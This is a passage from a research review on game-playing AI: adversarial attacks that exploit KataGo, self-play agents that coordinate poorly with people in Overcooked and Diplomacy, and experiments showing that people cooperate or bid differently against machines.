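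KataGo has since moved to transformers. An August 2026 announcement by the Go analysis service AI Sensei, *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, says that the new networks misread complicated fights less often, but it gives no results against cyclic attacks. Better reading might make the attacks harder, but the professional-level transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained still lost to them.

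### What a strong record can hide

These experiments concern the claim that a strong record can hide a serious weakness. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for practice and analysis since 2019, and it had beaten other leading programs. Wang and colleagues know of no one who had exploited the weakness before their adversary did, and millions of games of self-play had not removed it. The experiments don't show that strategies tuned to people are brittle, since KataGo wasn't tuned to people.

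Self-play can miss such a weakness because both players share it. If both copies of KataGo evaluate the endangered ring as safe, neither will try to surround it, so the mistake doesn't lose the game. Self-play can approach an equilibrium in theory, but KataGo's training could cover only a tiny part of a game with about 10^172 possible positions. Training against more varied opponents might expose more of these mistakes, but would take more computation.

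Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs could be unusually vulnerable, but KataGo is not the only one affected. They describe concurrent work by Timbers and colleagues, who trained a similar adversary against a copy of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play program. The adversary won 90% of games when the copy did not search and 65% when it searched with 800 visits.

These losses have led to a dispute over what "superhuman" means. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an online essay, argues against using the word because strong human players can beat the best programs. KataGo is clearly superhuman in ordinary games, the usual measure of strength at Go, but not if the word means never losing through a mistake that a competent human would avoid. Tseng and colleagues propose a standard like the second, and none of their defended programs meets it.

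### The objection that the victim stands still

The adversary could play a million games against a fixed copy of KataGo that did not learn from its defeats. This setup is realistic because people normally use a program whose network stays the same between updates, so an attacker with a copy can practise against it for as long as necessary. The contest may still seem unfair to KataGo, since a human professional would not keep falling for the same trap.

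KataGo's developers updated it, but attackers then found new versions of the cyclic attack that worked against the updated networks. KataGo also remained vulnerable through the nine rounds of alternating training, which gave it repeated chances to adapt. Pelrine's wins against other programs show that an attacker doesn't always need a copy of the target.

The objection still matters for how often such attacks would succeed in practice. Learning to stop any one attack took relatively little computing. Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them. A program that learned during a series of games might fix a weakness after a few defeats, before an attacker had gained much. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update in this way, but they tested only programs that stayed fixed while the attacker trained.

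## Agents trained with machines and then paired with people

Suppose two players each choose left or right at the same time. Both score 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. An agent learns this game by playing with a copy of itself. If the copies happen to match on left more often in the early rounds, learning strengthens that choice until both always choose left and score 1 every round. The agent then plays with people, who choose right 80% of the time. It scores 0.2 on average, while always choosing right would have scored 0.8.

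The game has two equilibria, one where both players choose left and one where both choose right, and training correctly found one of them. Unlike the equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game, these are not interchangeable, and a player who follows one scores nothing with a player who follows the other. The agent's score with people therefore depends on which one self-play happened to find.

The same trouble arises between machines. Researchers test for it with cross-play, pairing agents that were trained separately. If half of all training runs settle on left and half on right, agents from different runs average 0.5 in cross-play, compared with 1 in self-play. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) describes cross-play as an easy substitute for testing with new partners, since agents that can't play with agents from other runs of the same method are unlikely to do well with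 people. A good cross-play score is weaker evidence than a bad one, because if every run settled on left, the agents would play perfectly with one another and still score 0.2 with people.

### Unfamiliar situations and incompatible conventions

An agent can also fail with a new partner even when the two have no convention to agree on. Gessler and colleagues show this with a guessing game. Alice sees either a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, which lights a numbered bulb. Whether the number is odd or even depends only on the pet. Bob sees the bulb and guesses the pet, and the pair gains 10 points for a right answer and loses 10 for a wrong one.

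Bob could always answer correctly by checking whether the number was odd or even. Yet when the researchers trained ten pairs by self-play, the agents succeeded with their own partners and failed with others. Each Alice had settled on particular buttons, so each Bob learned what only a few bulbs meant. A Bob trained with an Alice that pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with every partner.

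Broader practice solves the guessing game but not the matching game. An agent that has practised with left-choosers and right-choosers knows both situations well, but in a single round it still needs information, such as records of what people usually do, to predict which kind of partner it has. Low scores with people can come from unfamiliar situations, incompatible conventions or both, and the two problems need different remedies.

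### Overcooked with a cloned human partner

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, studied the problem in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it, which earns 20 points for the team. The researchers designed five kitchens:

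| Layout | What makes it difficult |
|---|---|
| Cramped Room | The cooks easily bump into each other |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Each cook is better placed for some of the tasks |
| Coordination Ring | The cooks have to travel around a ring without blocking each other |
| Forced Coordination | Neither cook can make and deliver a soup alone |
| Counter Circuit | Passing onions across a counter is faster than carrying them around it |

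To model people, the researchers recorded pairs of online workers playing together and kept between 12 and 17 games for each kitchen. They split the games into two sets and trained a behavioural clone on each. One clone served as a training partner, and the other simulated a person in the tests.

They then compared several agents. One learned by self-play, and another came from a population of three agents that trained with one another. A human-aware agent started with self-play in most kitchens, then learned to play with the training clone. The researchers also used the training clone as a player.

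The agents trained without human data scored very well when paired with themselves, but much worse when paired with the test clone. They struggled to match even the training clone, which only imitated people. The human-aware agent did better than either.

Some of the drop was unavoidable, because the test clone was a weaker player than a trained agent. To measure how much, Carroll and colleagues trained another agent directly with the test clone. With the clone, this agent scored lower than the self-play agents did with each other, but far higher than they did with the clone. A better-matched partner could therefore have scored much higher with the same clone.

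The agents' behaviour suggests that both causes contributed. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agents had only used the top pot, so when a human partner filled the bottom one, the agent stood waiting for a soup from the top. In Coordination Ring, self-play agents usually acted as if all traffic in a given part of the task would go clockwise, or all of it anticlockwise. People followed no such rule, so the agent kept colliding with them until the people gave way. The human-aware agent used both pots, and when it carried onions it tended to adapt to its partner's route.

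### A planner that needed the exact model

Carroll and colleagues got similar results with a planning program, though the computation it required limited the test to two kitchens. The planner worked out a nearly optimal joint plan for both cooks, took the first step, and planned again based on what its partner did. It scored higher when paired with itself than the self-play agents did when paired with themselves, but its score fell sharply with the test clone, largely because it planned for a partner that moved without wasting time.

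The researchers also gave a planner a model of its partner. The planner did well when that model was the test clone itself. With the training clone, which was fitted to other games by similar people, the planner could do much worse than with no human model at all, because the two players got stuck in loops that lasted for the rest of the game. The researchers had made every player always choose its most likely action to keep the computation manageable, so no randomness broke the loops.

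This resembles the failure in poker, where a best response to one program won much less against a near-identical one. The agent that learned by trial and error with the training clone tolerated errors in the model better. It had trained with a partner that sometimes acted at random, which may have prepared it for more situations.

### The smaller effect with real people

Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people online. Each played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The human-aware agent outscored both agents trained without human data in three kitchens and roughly tied with the better of them in the other two. In some cases, a person paired with the human-aware agent also scored higher than two people playing together.

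The overall advantage was statistically significant but smaller than in the tests with the clone. The main analysis leaves out games in which participants did not try to cooperate and mostly watched the agent or got in its way. With those games included, the advantage over plain self-play was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

People probably narrowed the difference by adapting. In Cramped Room, a self-play agent carrying soup kept trying to go right and then down, even when someone was in the way. People noticed and moved. The clone couldn't learn during a game, so tests with it exaggerate how badly a self-play agent does with a person who has time to work out the agent's habits. The human-aware agent benefited less because people had less to adapt to. It also had a poor model of people in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, the two kitchens where the clones played worst.

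### How much broader experience helps

The clone might have helped simply by exposing the agent to more varied situations, whether or not the clone played like a person. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, partly because training in a population of agents should also add variety but had not solved the problem. They did not rule it out, however, and their population had only three agents.

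Gessler and colleagues tested the effect of variety directly. They trained ten agents in each kitchen by ordinary self-play. They then trained ten more by self-play, but started each game partway through, from a situation that had arisen when two of the ten agents played together. The researchers collected new situations ten times during training. Each agent still trained only with itself, so the agents had no chance to develop shared conventions. The table gives average scores.

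| Layout | Ordinary training: self-play | Ordinary training: cross-play | Varied starts: self-play | Varied starts: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Varied starting points removed nearly all of the gap between self-play and cross-play in Forced Coordination, 58% of it in Counter Circuit and 40% in Coordination Ring. Gessler and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar situations explain most of the failures in Overcooked. That fits Forced Coordination well, but in Coordination Ring the agents still lost about a quarter of their score when they changed partners. Cooks can go around that kitchen either way, so some of the remaining gap may come from conventions.

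The experiment's design also favoured training on varied starting situations. These came from games among the same ten agents that later met in cross-play, so each agent practised the situations its test partners tended to create. A developer training an agent to play with people would need people, or a good imitation of them, to collect the situations that people tend to create.

Results from the Cramped Room kitchen show why cross-play can't replace tests with people. Separately trained agents cooperated almost perfectly there, but Carroll and colleagues found that the human-aware agent did better with people than self-play agents did. Machines trained in the same way can share habits that people lack. When Gessler and colleagues tried the agents that Carroll's team had released, even the human-aware one could fail in this kitchen if a person left plates on several counters. Some agents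 stood in a corner or repeatedly picked up an onion and put it down.

### Private signals in Hanabi and Overcooked

Conventions matter more when one player knows something the other needs to know. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, players see one another's cards but not their own, and can give only limited hints. Carroll and colleagues describe agents that learned to hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was safe to play. This worked perfectly between two copies of the agent, but a person would take the hint to be about colour and might hold on to the card.

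The original Overcooked has no hidden information, so Gessler and colleagues designed new kitchens in which only one cook can see the recipe. Self-play agents invented signals, such as putting a certain ingredient on the middle counter. In one simple kitchen, they averaged 154 points with their own partners and −55 with others, because the team lost points for delivering the wrong soup. Varying the starting conditions raised the score with other partners only to −17.

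That kitchen had a button that showed the recipe to both cooks for a small penalty. An agent that used it could have worked with any partner that understood the display, but agents trained by self-play learned to avoid the penalty by using a private signal. A strategy that works slightly better with a familiar partner can therefore be useless with a stranger.

Broader experience helped more in a kitchen where the cook who knew the recipe could show it by starting to cook. Cross-play scores there rose from 36 to 112, while self-play scores stayed at about 170. Adding an ingredient to the pot helps make the soup and also signals the recipe, so it means much the same with any partner, like the odd and even bulbs in the guessing game.

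### Varied partners in varied kitchens

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, varied both the partners and the kitchens used in training. They first trained a group of agents by self-play across many computer-generated kitchens and saved copies from early, middle and late in training, to get partners of different skill. They then trained a new agent to cooperate with these partners, again across many kitchens. The new agent also had to predict what the kitchen would look like one step later, which requires some idea of what its partner will do.

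A simpler task shows why varied surroundings weren't enough. Two agents on a grid score only if both reach the same one of two goals and stay there, much as in the matching game. Agents trained by self-play with many goal positions coped with new positions but did worse with new partners. When both the positions and the partners were new, they scored about half as much as the agent trained with varied partners. Agents trained with a single arrangement of goals failed in new arrangements.

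The partners in Overcooked had also formed different conventions. When holding an onion in one corner of Coordination Ring, some set off clockwise and others anticlockwise. An agent that trains with both groups can't rely on either direction, so it has a reason to watch its partner.

Zhang and colleagues recruited 73 people and assigned each to one of two kitchens, Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. Everyone played one short game with each of six types of agent, in random order. The agent trained with varied partners and kitchens scored significantly higher on average than each of the other five. People also rated it more adaptable and less frustrating, and said it got in their way less. It had never trained in either kitchen, while four of the other five had trained in the kitchen where they were tested.

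The agent seems to adapt to its partner during play. In one situation in Coordination Ring, it holds an onion while one pot has two onions and the other has one. With a skilled partner, it tends to use the nearer pot and leave the partner to add the last onion. With an unskilled partner, it more often completes the fuller pot so that at least one soup starts cooking. It also predicted people's movements better than chance.

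This suggests that developers can train agents to work fairly well with people without using human data, at least in small kitchens where all the information is visible. The human test didn't include an agent trained with a model that imitates human play, so it doesn't show whether human data would have helped further. It also didn't include kitchens with hidden recipes, where varied experience had helped much less.

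### Diplomacy with two players

Diplomacy is a much larger game. Normally, seven players command armies and fleets on a map of Europe and compete for 34 supply centres. A player who controls 18 wins outright. On each turn, everyone writes orders in secret and reveals them at the same time. A unit can hold, move, carry an army across water or support another unit, including another player's. In the no-press version used in the experiments below, players can't send messages, so they have to signal their intentions through their orders.

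Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA without any human games. A player often has more than 10^20 possible combinations of orders in a turn, so DORA considers only a small set of promising ones. It works as follows:

1. A neural network suggests up to 50 combinations of orders for each player.
2. DORA estimates the value of the resulting positions with another network and computes an approximate equilibrium among the suggested combinations.
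3. It looks for better combinations by changing the orders of a few neighbouring units, and adds any that would beat the current equilibrium.
4. It plays its part of the equilibrium, and both networks learn from the result.

The researchers first tested DORA in a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria. Five leading players from an online Diplomacy site, including its top-ranked player, could practise against DORA as much as they liked. They then played 26 games that counted. DORA scored 87%, or 78% after an adjustment for luck in its own random choices.

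Two-player Diplomacy is zero-sum, so DORA didn't need to know how people play, and learning without them did not handicap it against them. It was still far from an equilibrium. When Bakhtin and colleagues trained another agent specifically to defeat it, that agent won about 90% of games. As with KataGo, DORA's record against experts did not show how it would do against a worst-case opponent.

### Diplomacy with seven players

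With seven players, the total score is still fixed, but two players can gain together at the expense of a third. In the experiments, a player's share of a drawn game is proportional to the square of the number of centres held. If three players survive with 14, 10 and 10 centres, they score 49%, 25% and 25%. Seven equally good players would average one-seventh each, or 14.3%.

The main opponent was SearchBot, which Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020) describe in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*. SearchBot learned to imitate people from 46,148 online games. During play, it looks one turn ahead for an approximate equilibrium, assuming that everyone will then play as its imitation model predicts. Its average score in 116 anonymous games with people was 26.6%, and it ranked 17th of 901 players on the site. It was therefore a reasonable substitute for a field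 of strong players who follow human conventions.

Bakhtin and colleagues put one copy of an agent in games with six copies of another. They also included an agent that began with networks trained on human games and improved through self-play. The table shows the lone agent's average score.

| Lone agent | Among six SearchBots | Among six DORAs | Among six agents started from human play |
|---|---|---|---|
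| SearchBot | – | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| DORA | 11.0% | – | 2.2% |
| Agent started from human play | 36.3% | 3.2% | – |

A lone DORA scored slightly below the 14.3% average among SearchBots, while a lone SearchBot scored close to zero among DORAs. If one agent were simply stronger, it should have scored above average when alone among copies of the other, but neither did.

Another comparison removed differences in method. The researchers trained DORA again from a different random starting point. The agent from one run scored 7.5% when playing with six copies of the agent from the other run, which scored 3.2% when the roles were reversed. Like left-choosers and right-choosers, each agent did well among copies of itself and badly among copies of the other.

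When two neighbours in the game want to attack a third player, one can move in while the other supports, or they can swap roles. Either plan works if both follow it, but a support order is useless unless it exactly matches the move. If each expects the other to attack, both give support and nobody moves. Groups that settle such questions differently can each play well among themselves but fail when mixed.

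These results don't separate the effect of conventions from the effect of unfamiliar situations as clearly as the Overcooked experiment did. A lone SearchBot among DORAs also faces positions that are rare in human games. But because players need to match orders, conventions would matter even if every position were familiar.

Starting from human play led to a much better result among SearchBots, but self-play gradually undid part of the benefit as the agent moved away from human conventions. The 36.3% score came after 50,000 updates to the networks, and by 300,000 updates it had fallen to 28.4%. For both scores, the network that suggested orders during training kept imitating people. When the researchers let self-play change that network as well, the agent scored 20.5% after 100,000 updates and 18.6% after 300,000.

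### Keeping self-play close to human play

In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) kept the human influence throughout training. They note that plain self-play had already produced poor partners for people in Diplomacy and Hanabi. They argue that more computing power wouldn't solve this, because a complex game can have many workable conventions and people use only a few of them.

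Their method first trains a network to imitate people. This gives a policy τ, which assigns a probability τ(a) to each action a in a given position. The agent then looks for a policy π that maximises

expected value − λ × D(π, τ), where D(π, τ) = Σ π(a) log(π(a) / τ(a)).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero if the agent plays exactly like the imitation, and it grows quickly if the agent relies on actions that people seldom take. The number λ sets the price of departing from human play. If action a has expected value Q(a), the best policy chooses it with a probability proportional to

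τ(a) × exp(Q(a) / λ).

This is quantal response with human habits built in, except that λ works in the opposite direction. A larger λ keeps the agent closer to the imitation, at the expense of pursuing value. Suppose people choose one action 99% of the time and another 1%. For the agent to choose them equally often, the rare action must be worth about 4.6λ more. At λ = 0.1, that is an extra 46 percentage points of expected score, which is almost never available, while at λ = 0.0001 it is less than 0.05 points.

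In the matching game, the penalty can eliminate the wrong convention, which is choosing left. People choose right 80% of the time, so an agent that imitates them matches them 68% of the time. If two copies of an agent train together with λ = 0.5, the only stable outcome is for both to choose right about 96% of the time. Such an agent would match people 78% of the time, close to the maximum of 80%. At λ = 0.1, the penalty is too weak, and two copies that began by choosing left would keep doing so.

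No single λ suits every human player, since some are careful and others mostly follow habit. Bakhtin and colleagues' agent therefore treats the other players as a mixture of types with different values of λ. After the first turn, the agent chooses its own orders with λ = 0.0001, so the penalty hardly restricts them. It therefore plays close to a best response to players who follow human habits but avoid many bad mistakes.

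The agent, Diplodocus, has two versions. Diplodocus-High trained with λ values of 0.01 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-Low with 0.0001 and 0.1. Both kept the same imitation of human play as a reference throughout self-play. During training, Diplodocus-High became much stronger against human-like programs while still predicting human orders well. DORA and another agent without the penalty did far worse on both measures.

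### The 200-game tournament

Bakhtin and colleagues tested four agents in a tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that one player was a machine but not which one. DORA had trained only with machines, while BRBot had learned an approximate best response to a model that imitated people. The two versions of Diplodocus fell between them in how closely they were tuned to that model.

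| Agent | Games | Average score | Standard error | Rank among 43 regular participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 50 | 27% | 4 | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 50 | 26% | 4 | 3 |
| BRBot | 50 | 23% | 4 | 6 |
| DORA | 50 | 13% | 3 | 32 |

The rankings include people and agents with at least five games and use Elo ratings, which adjust for the strength of the opposition and the country a player was assigned. DORA, which had almost wiped out SearchBot when six copies of DORA played against it, scored about average in games with people. Both versions of Diplodocus scored about twice as much, and sampling error is unlikely to explain a difference that large.

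The tournament was too small to rank the other three agents. Diplodocus-High's lead over BRBot was smaller than the margin of error, and Bakhtin and colleagues say the results don't prove that Diplodocus is better than the best people. BRBot was tuned directly to a model of people, and it did well with real people even though the model was imperfect.

Three expert players also reviewed games without knowing which agent was which. All three picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and the one they would most like to work with, although one thought Diplodocus-Low was very weak. One expert said DORA misjudged what people were likely to do and didn't allow for vindictiveness. In one game as Turkey, it repeatedly played as if Russia would not attack.

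The comments on BRBot describe a different fault. It kept offering support to other players, sometimes to all of them at once. One expert said that signalling friendship to everyone is the same as signalling nothing. BRBot may have learned that the imitation of human play rewarded these offers, while real players could see that it made them to everyone and would still betray an ally when it could.

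### How Diplodocus does among machines

The two Diplodocus agents, which stay close to human play, also scored highest against other programs. Bakhtin and colleagues tested each agent in 1,000 games with a pool of eight other programs, filling the seven seats at random. Diplodocus-Low averaged 29% and Diplodocus-High 28%. An improved version of the 2021 agent that had started from human play came next with 20%, followed by BRBot with 18%, DORA with 13% and SearchBot with 7%.

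Diplodocus therefore did no worse among these programs than in the tournament, and its lead over BRBot was much clearer. This fits the poor results of best responses against opponents they weren't designed for. Most of the programs in the pool looked ahead before choosing their orders, so they didn't play exactly like the imitation of human players that BRBot had trained with.

But all eight programs were built on imitations of people. Some added search, and one had improved through self-play with a strong penalty for departing from human play. All eight roughly followed the conventions that Diplodocus had learned. The test shows that Diplodocus can play well with machines that resemble people, but not whether it can play well with machines that have developed their own conventions.

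The tests did not include games with one Diplodocus and six DORAs. The closest evidence is the 2021 result in which the agent that started from human play averaged 36.3% against SearchBots but only 3.2% against DORAs. Its human background may not explain the low score, because a DORA from the second training run also scored 3.2% against the same six opponents.

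## How people play differently when the opponent is a machine

Researchers usually fit models of human play to games between people. A program that uses such a model depends on people treating it the way they treat each other, and several experiments have found that they often don't.

In the trust game, the first player can end the game immediately, which gives each player 30 points, or let the second player decide the outcome. The second player can then share, which gives each player 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. Trusting the second player earns the first player more points on average than ending the game if the second player shares more than 43% of the time.

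*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai et al., 2025) compared 600 people in Japan with 604 Americans from an earlier study. When a human first player had trusted them, 75% of the Americans shared. When the first player was an AI agent that trusted people as often as humans did, only 34% shared. A program tuned to the American games between people would trust, because the expected return from trusting in those games is about 53 points. Against Americans who knew it was a machine, trusting would earn about 24 points, less than ending the game would. In Japan, 66% shared with a person and 56% with the AI agent, so trusting would have earned more than ending the game in both cases.

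The program's opponent model could be perfectly accurate for the games that supplied its data, but putting a machine in one of the seats changes how people play, so the new games differ from the ones in the data.

### An auction in which both bidders pay

People might play differently because of what they believe about an opponent or because of how the opponent plays. Ferraz and Houf (2026) separated these effects in *People escalate against a competitor labelled human*. Each of their 1,395 UK participants played 30 rounds of an auction against a single opponent, for a prize of 100 points per round.

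Players click a button to raise their bid to 5 points above the highest bid so far. The round ends when the player who is behind concedes or does nothing for ten seconds. Both players then lose the points they bid, but only the higher bidder gets the 100-point prize. If the bids are 60 and 55, the winner gains 40 points overall and the loser loses 55.

These rules encourage escalation. A player who has bid 95 against an opponent's 100 loses 95 points by conceding. Bidding 105 would cut the loss to 5 if the opponent then gave up, but the opponent has the same reason to continue. Players can raise their bids while already ahead, which reduces their gain from winning but may discourage the other player. Both players would do much better by taking turns to win with a single bid of 5, since each would then earn 95 points every other round.

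Participants faced either another person or one of two agents. Ferraz and Houf trained the agents on about 104,000 decisions from 206 pairs of people who knew they were playing people. AI-Imitate learned by behavioural cloning. AI-Optimal learned from the same decisions but gave more weight to those that led to better results than usual in similar situations. A penalty kept it close to AI-Imitate, much as Diplodocus stayed close to human play in Diplomacy. Neither agent adapted during a match, and Ferraz and Houf do not claim AI-Optimal played optimally.

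Before playing, participants read one of several true descriptions of their opponent. Some said it was a human, "an AI trained to imitate humans", "an AI trained to play optimally" or simply "an AI". Others gave an even chance of two types, and some mentioned only "an opponent". Nobody who was told the opponent was definitely human faced an AI. But people who read about "an opponent" could face any of the three types, so the researchers could estimate the effect of the description separately from that of the opponent.

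### The effect of the description and the effect of the opponent

With the actual opponent held constant, telling people that they were or might be playing a human raised the median price by 6.7% of the prize. Describing the opponent as an AI trained to play optimally lowered it by 8.8%. Describing it as "an AI" or "an AI trained to imitate humans" had no detectable effect. The machine's described aim therefore seems to have mattered more than the fact that it was a machine.

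The descriptions changed how often people raised their bids while already ahead, but had no detectable effect on how often they responded when behind. Ferraz and Houf suggest that an opponent who might be human may bring out a competitive motive, while pushing harder against an optimising machine may seem futile. They did not test these explanations.

The description may affect people even if they don't believe it. After the last round, 61% of those who had read that their opponent was definitely human guessed that it was an AI. However, they may have believed the description while bidding and changed their minds later.

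Facing an agent also lowered prices, regardless of the description. But pairs with an agent were less likely than human pairs to finish with positive totals for both players. This may be partly because the agents were designed never to concede when they were only one 5-point step behind. A participant could not win by bidding 5 and waiting, so the players could not take turns winning with the lowest bid. The lower rate of joint success may therefore reflect these two agents more than machines in general.

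Other differences between sessions could have contributed to the description effects, because Ferraz and Houf assigned treatments by session and spread the twelve sessions over about six weeks.

### Why the agents' average and typical results differ

AI-Optimal earned an average of 171 points over 30 rounds, while AI-Imitate lost an average of 12. The medians were −85 and −102, so both agents lost points in more than half of their matches.

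A few large wins can make an agent's mean score positive even when its median is negative. An agent could earn up to 95 points a round, or 2,850 over a match, from someone who always gave up immediately. If it lost 100 points in each of eight matches and won 1,250 in each of two others, its mean would be +170 and its median −100.

Giving more weight to successful decisions raised the mean by 183 points but the median by only 17, which is less than one point a round, so most of the improvement came from matches that were far from typical. AI-Optimal may have won more from people who gave up easily, or it may have avoided some very expensive rounds, but the averages don't show which. The number of rounds won doesn't show this either. AI-Optimal won slightly fewer than AI-Imitate (49.9% compared with 51.3%), but winning a round at a price above 100 is worse than conceding it early.

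The average that matters depends on how someone uses the agent. A company that ran AI-Optimal in thousands of similar auctions could expect a profit overall, while a person who used it for one match would probably lose points.

The agents' training data came entirely from people who had read that their opponent was human, the description that tends to raise prices. The people the agents later faced had all read a different description. To measure how much this mismatch hurt the agents' performance, researchers would need to train another agent on games between people and machines and compare the results.

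### A guessing game against language models

Beliefs about machines can change people's choices even in a one-round game. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) reports an experiment in which 72 people each played in a group of three and chose a number from 0 to 100. The player whose number was closest to two-thirds of the group's average won £3, and tied players split the prize.

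The only equilibrium is for everyone to choose zero. If all three chose 30, the target would be 20, and a player who switched to a slightly lower number would win the whole prize. The same is true of any shared number above zero. If the numbers differ, the player with the highest number never wins and has a reason to go lower. If all three choose zero, nobody gains by switching. A player who switched to 9 would raise the target only to 2, which is closer to zero than to 9.

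Zero can still be a poor choice against real people. If the other two players choose 30 and 40, a player who chooses zero brings the target to 15.6 and narrowly loses to the player who chose 30. Choosing 20 would make the target exactly 20 and win.

Participants played against other people and then against two language models, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2. They chose an average of 29 against people and 23 against the models. The share choosing zero rose from 4.2% against people to 15.3% against the models, and participants with strong strategic reasoning were more likely than others to choose zero against the models. Half of the participants chose a lower number against the models than against people, but 38% chose a higher one.

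Of the 11 people who chose zero against the models, six said the models could reason their way to zero. Another four expected the models to cooperate by choosing the same number and sharing the prize. Both predictions were wrong, because each of the two models chose 50 when the researchers asked for a number. Zero would still have won, since any number below 50 beats two players who choose 50.

Practice may explain some of the difference, because everyone played against people first. In one of the four sessions, this version of the game against people was also the first task. Without that session, the gap between the averages falls from 6 points to 4 and is no longer statistically significant. The rise in zero choices remains about as large, from 5.6% to 16.7%, but with only 54 people it isn't statistically significant either (p = 0.066).

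The models in this experiment are now very old, and people may expect different things of newer ones. A program that predicts human guesses from past games between people would need information about what its opponents currently think of machines.

### The prisoner's dilemma with an imitator and an optimiser

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player chooses to cooperate or defect. Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024), in *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation*, used a version in which both players earn 90 points if they cooperate and 40 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 120 and the other earns nothing. Defecting always earns a player more points in a single round, but players who expect to meet again may cooperate to protect future earnings.

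The 1,847 participants played ten repeated games online, each with a new partner. After every round, the game continued with a fixed probability of 40%, 55% or 85%. Some participants played with other people, and others against one of two algorithms, an imitator or an optimiser. At the start of each game, the imitator picked a person from the human games and copied what that person had done in similar situations. The optimiser had learned to earn as much as possible against the imitator. Participants knew which type of opponent they had.

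Blonski and colleagues chose the probabilities to test a theory about when people cooperate. Suppose a player thinks the other is equally likely to always defect or to cooperate until betrayed. If δ is the probability of another round, the player's expected total from cooperating until betrayed is

½ × [90/(1 − δ) + 40δ/(1 − δ)],

and the expected total from always defecting is

½ × [120 + 40δ/(1 − δ) + 40/(1 − δ)].

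The two are equal at δ = 7/12, or about 58%. The optimiser's first moves were consistent with this threshold, since it always defected at 40% and 55% and always cooperated at 85%.

People were less consistent, and they cooperated less with machines. At the two lower probabilities, they cooperated with other people in 47% of first rounds, with the imitator in 28% and with the optimiser in 9%. The imitator behaved like the human partners on average, so the drop from 47% to 28% suggests people treated it differently because it was a machine.

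The table shows average earnings per round. The optimiser had trained against human-like play, but it earned less from people than people earned from one another.

| Chance of another round | People playing people | Imitator playing people | Optimiser playing people | People playing the optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 57 | 46 | 47 | 37 |
| 55% | 61 | 47 | 45 | 37 |
| 85% | 70 | 63 | 56 | 87 |

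The optimiser did clearly worse than the imitator when the chance of another round was 85%, and no more than one point better at any setting. Much of this is due to its training partner. When the chance of another round was 40%, people cooperated with other people in 41% of first rounds, so a player who defected against them would average 73 points in that round. But people cooperated with the optimiser only 10% of the time, which reduces the average to 48.

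Learning also contributed to the drop. More than half of the participants began their first game by cooperating, whatever their opponent. They then learned that the optimiser always defected at the lower probabilities, and by the tenth game hardly anyone cooperated with it. The main figures leave out each person's first three games. The imitator replayed recorded behaviour and could not learn from one game to the next, so training against it did not prepare the optimiser for people who could learn.

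At 85%, the optimiser failed in the opposite way. It always began by cooperating, but people began by cooperating with it only 57% of the time, compared with 77% with other people. People earned far more than the optimiser in these games, which means they defected against it much more often than it defected against them.

### Why findings on cooperation with machines conflict

Other experiments have found smaller differences or none. *Exploiting the machine* (Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2025) compared human partners with an artificial agent that acted on behalf of a person. People were about as likely to cooperate with the agent as with a human in single games, but less likely in games with a known number of rounds. Some people defected even though they expected their partner to cooperate, and they were more likely to do this to the agent.

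In single prisoner's dilemma games, Karpus and colleagues found that Americans cooperated with people 49% of the time and with AI agents 36% of the time, while in Japan both rates were just over 40%. The American data came from *Algorithm exploitation* (2021), an earlier study by several of the same researchers, which also found that people trusted AI partners but were less willing to cooperate with them than with people. On a scale from 0 to 6, people who had exploited a cooperative AI agent in either of the two games rated their guilt at 2.5 in Japan and 0.7 in the United States.

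Communication can also reduce the difference, at least with some machines. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) had people exchange messages with a new partner before each of ten rounds. People cooperated about as much with language-model agents told to be "fair", but to give slightly more weight to their own interests, as they did with human partners. They cooperated less with agents told to be purely cooperative, although those agents kept their promises more reliably than the fair ones. They cooperated least with selfish agents.

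In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) studied 234 people, most of whom played repeated games with GPT-5.2. Without messages, people cooperated in 49% of rounds. A single chat before each game raised this to 84%, and chatting before every round made almost no further difference. When they chatted before every round, people cooperated about 8 percentage points more with GPT-5.2 than with another person, although the gap was no longer statistically significant in the last three games.

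| Experiment | Machine partner | Type of game | Cooperation compared with a human partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karpus and colleagues, United States | Copied human cooperation rates | Single | Lower |
| Karpus and colleagues, Japan | Copied human cooperation rates | Single | About the same |
| Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues | Acted on behalf of a person | Single | About the same |
| Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues | Acted on behalf of a person | Repeated | Lower |
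| Blonski and colleagues | Imitator or optimiser | Repeated | Lower |
| Wang and colleagues | Fair language model | Single, with messages | About the same |
| Wang and colleagues | Cooperative or selfish language model | Single, with messages | Lower |
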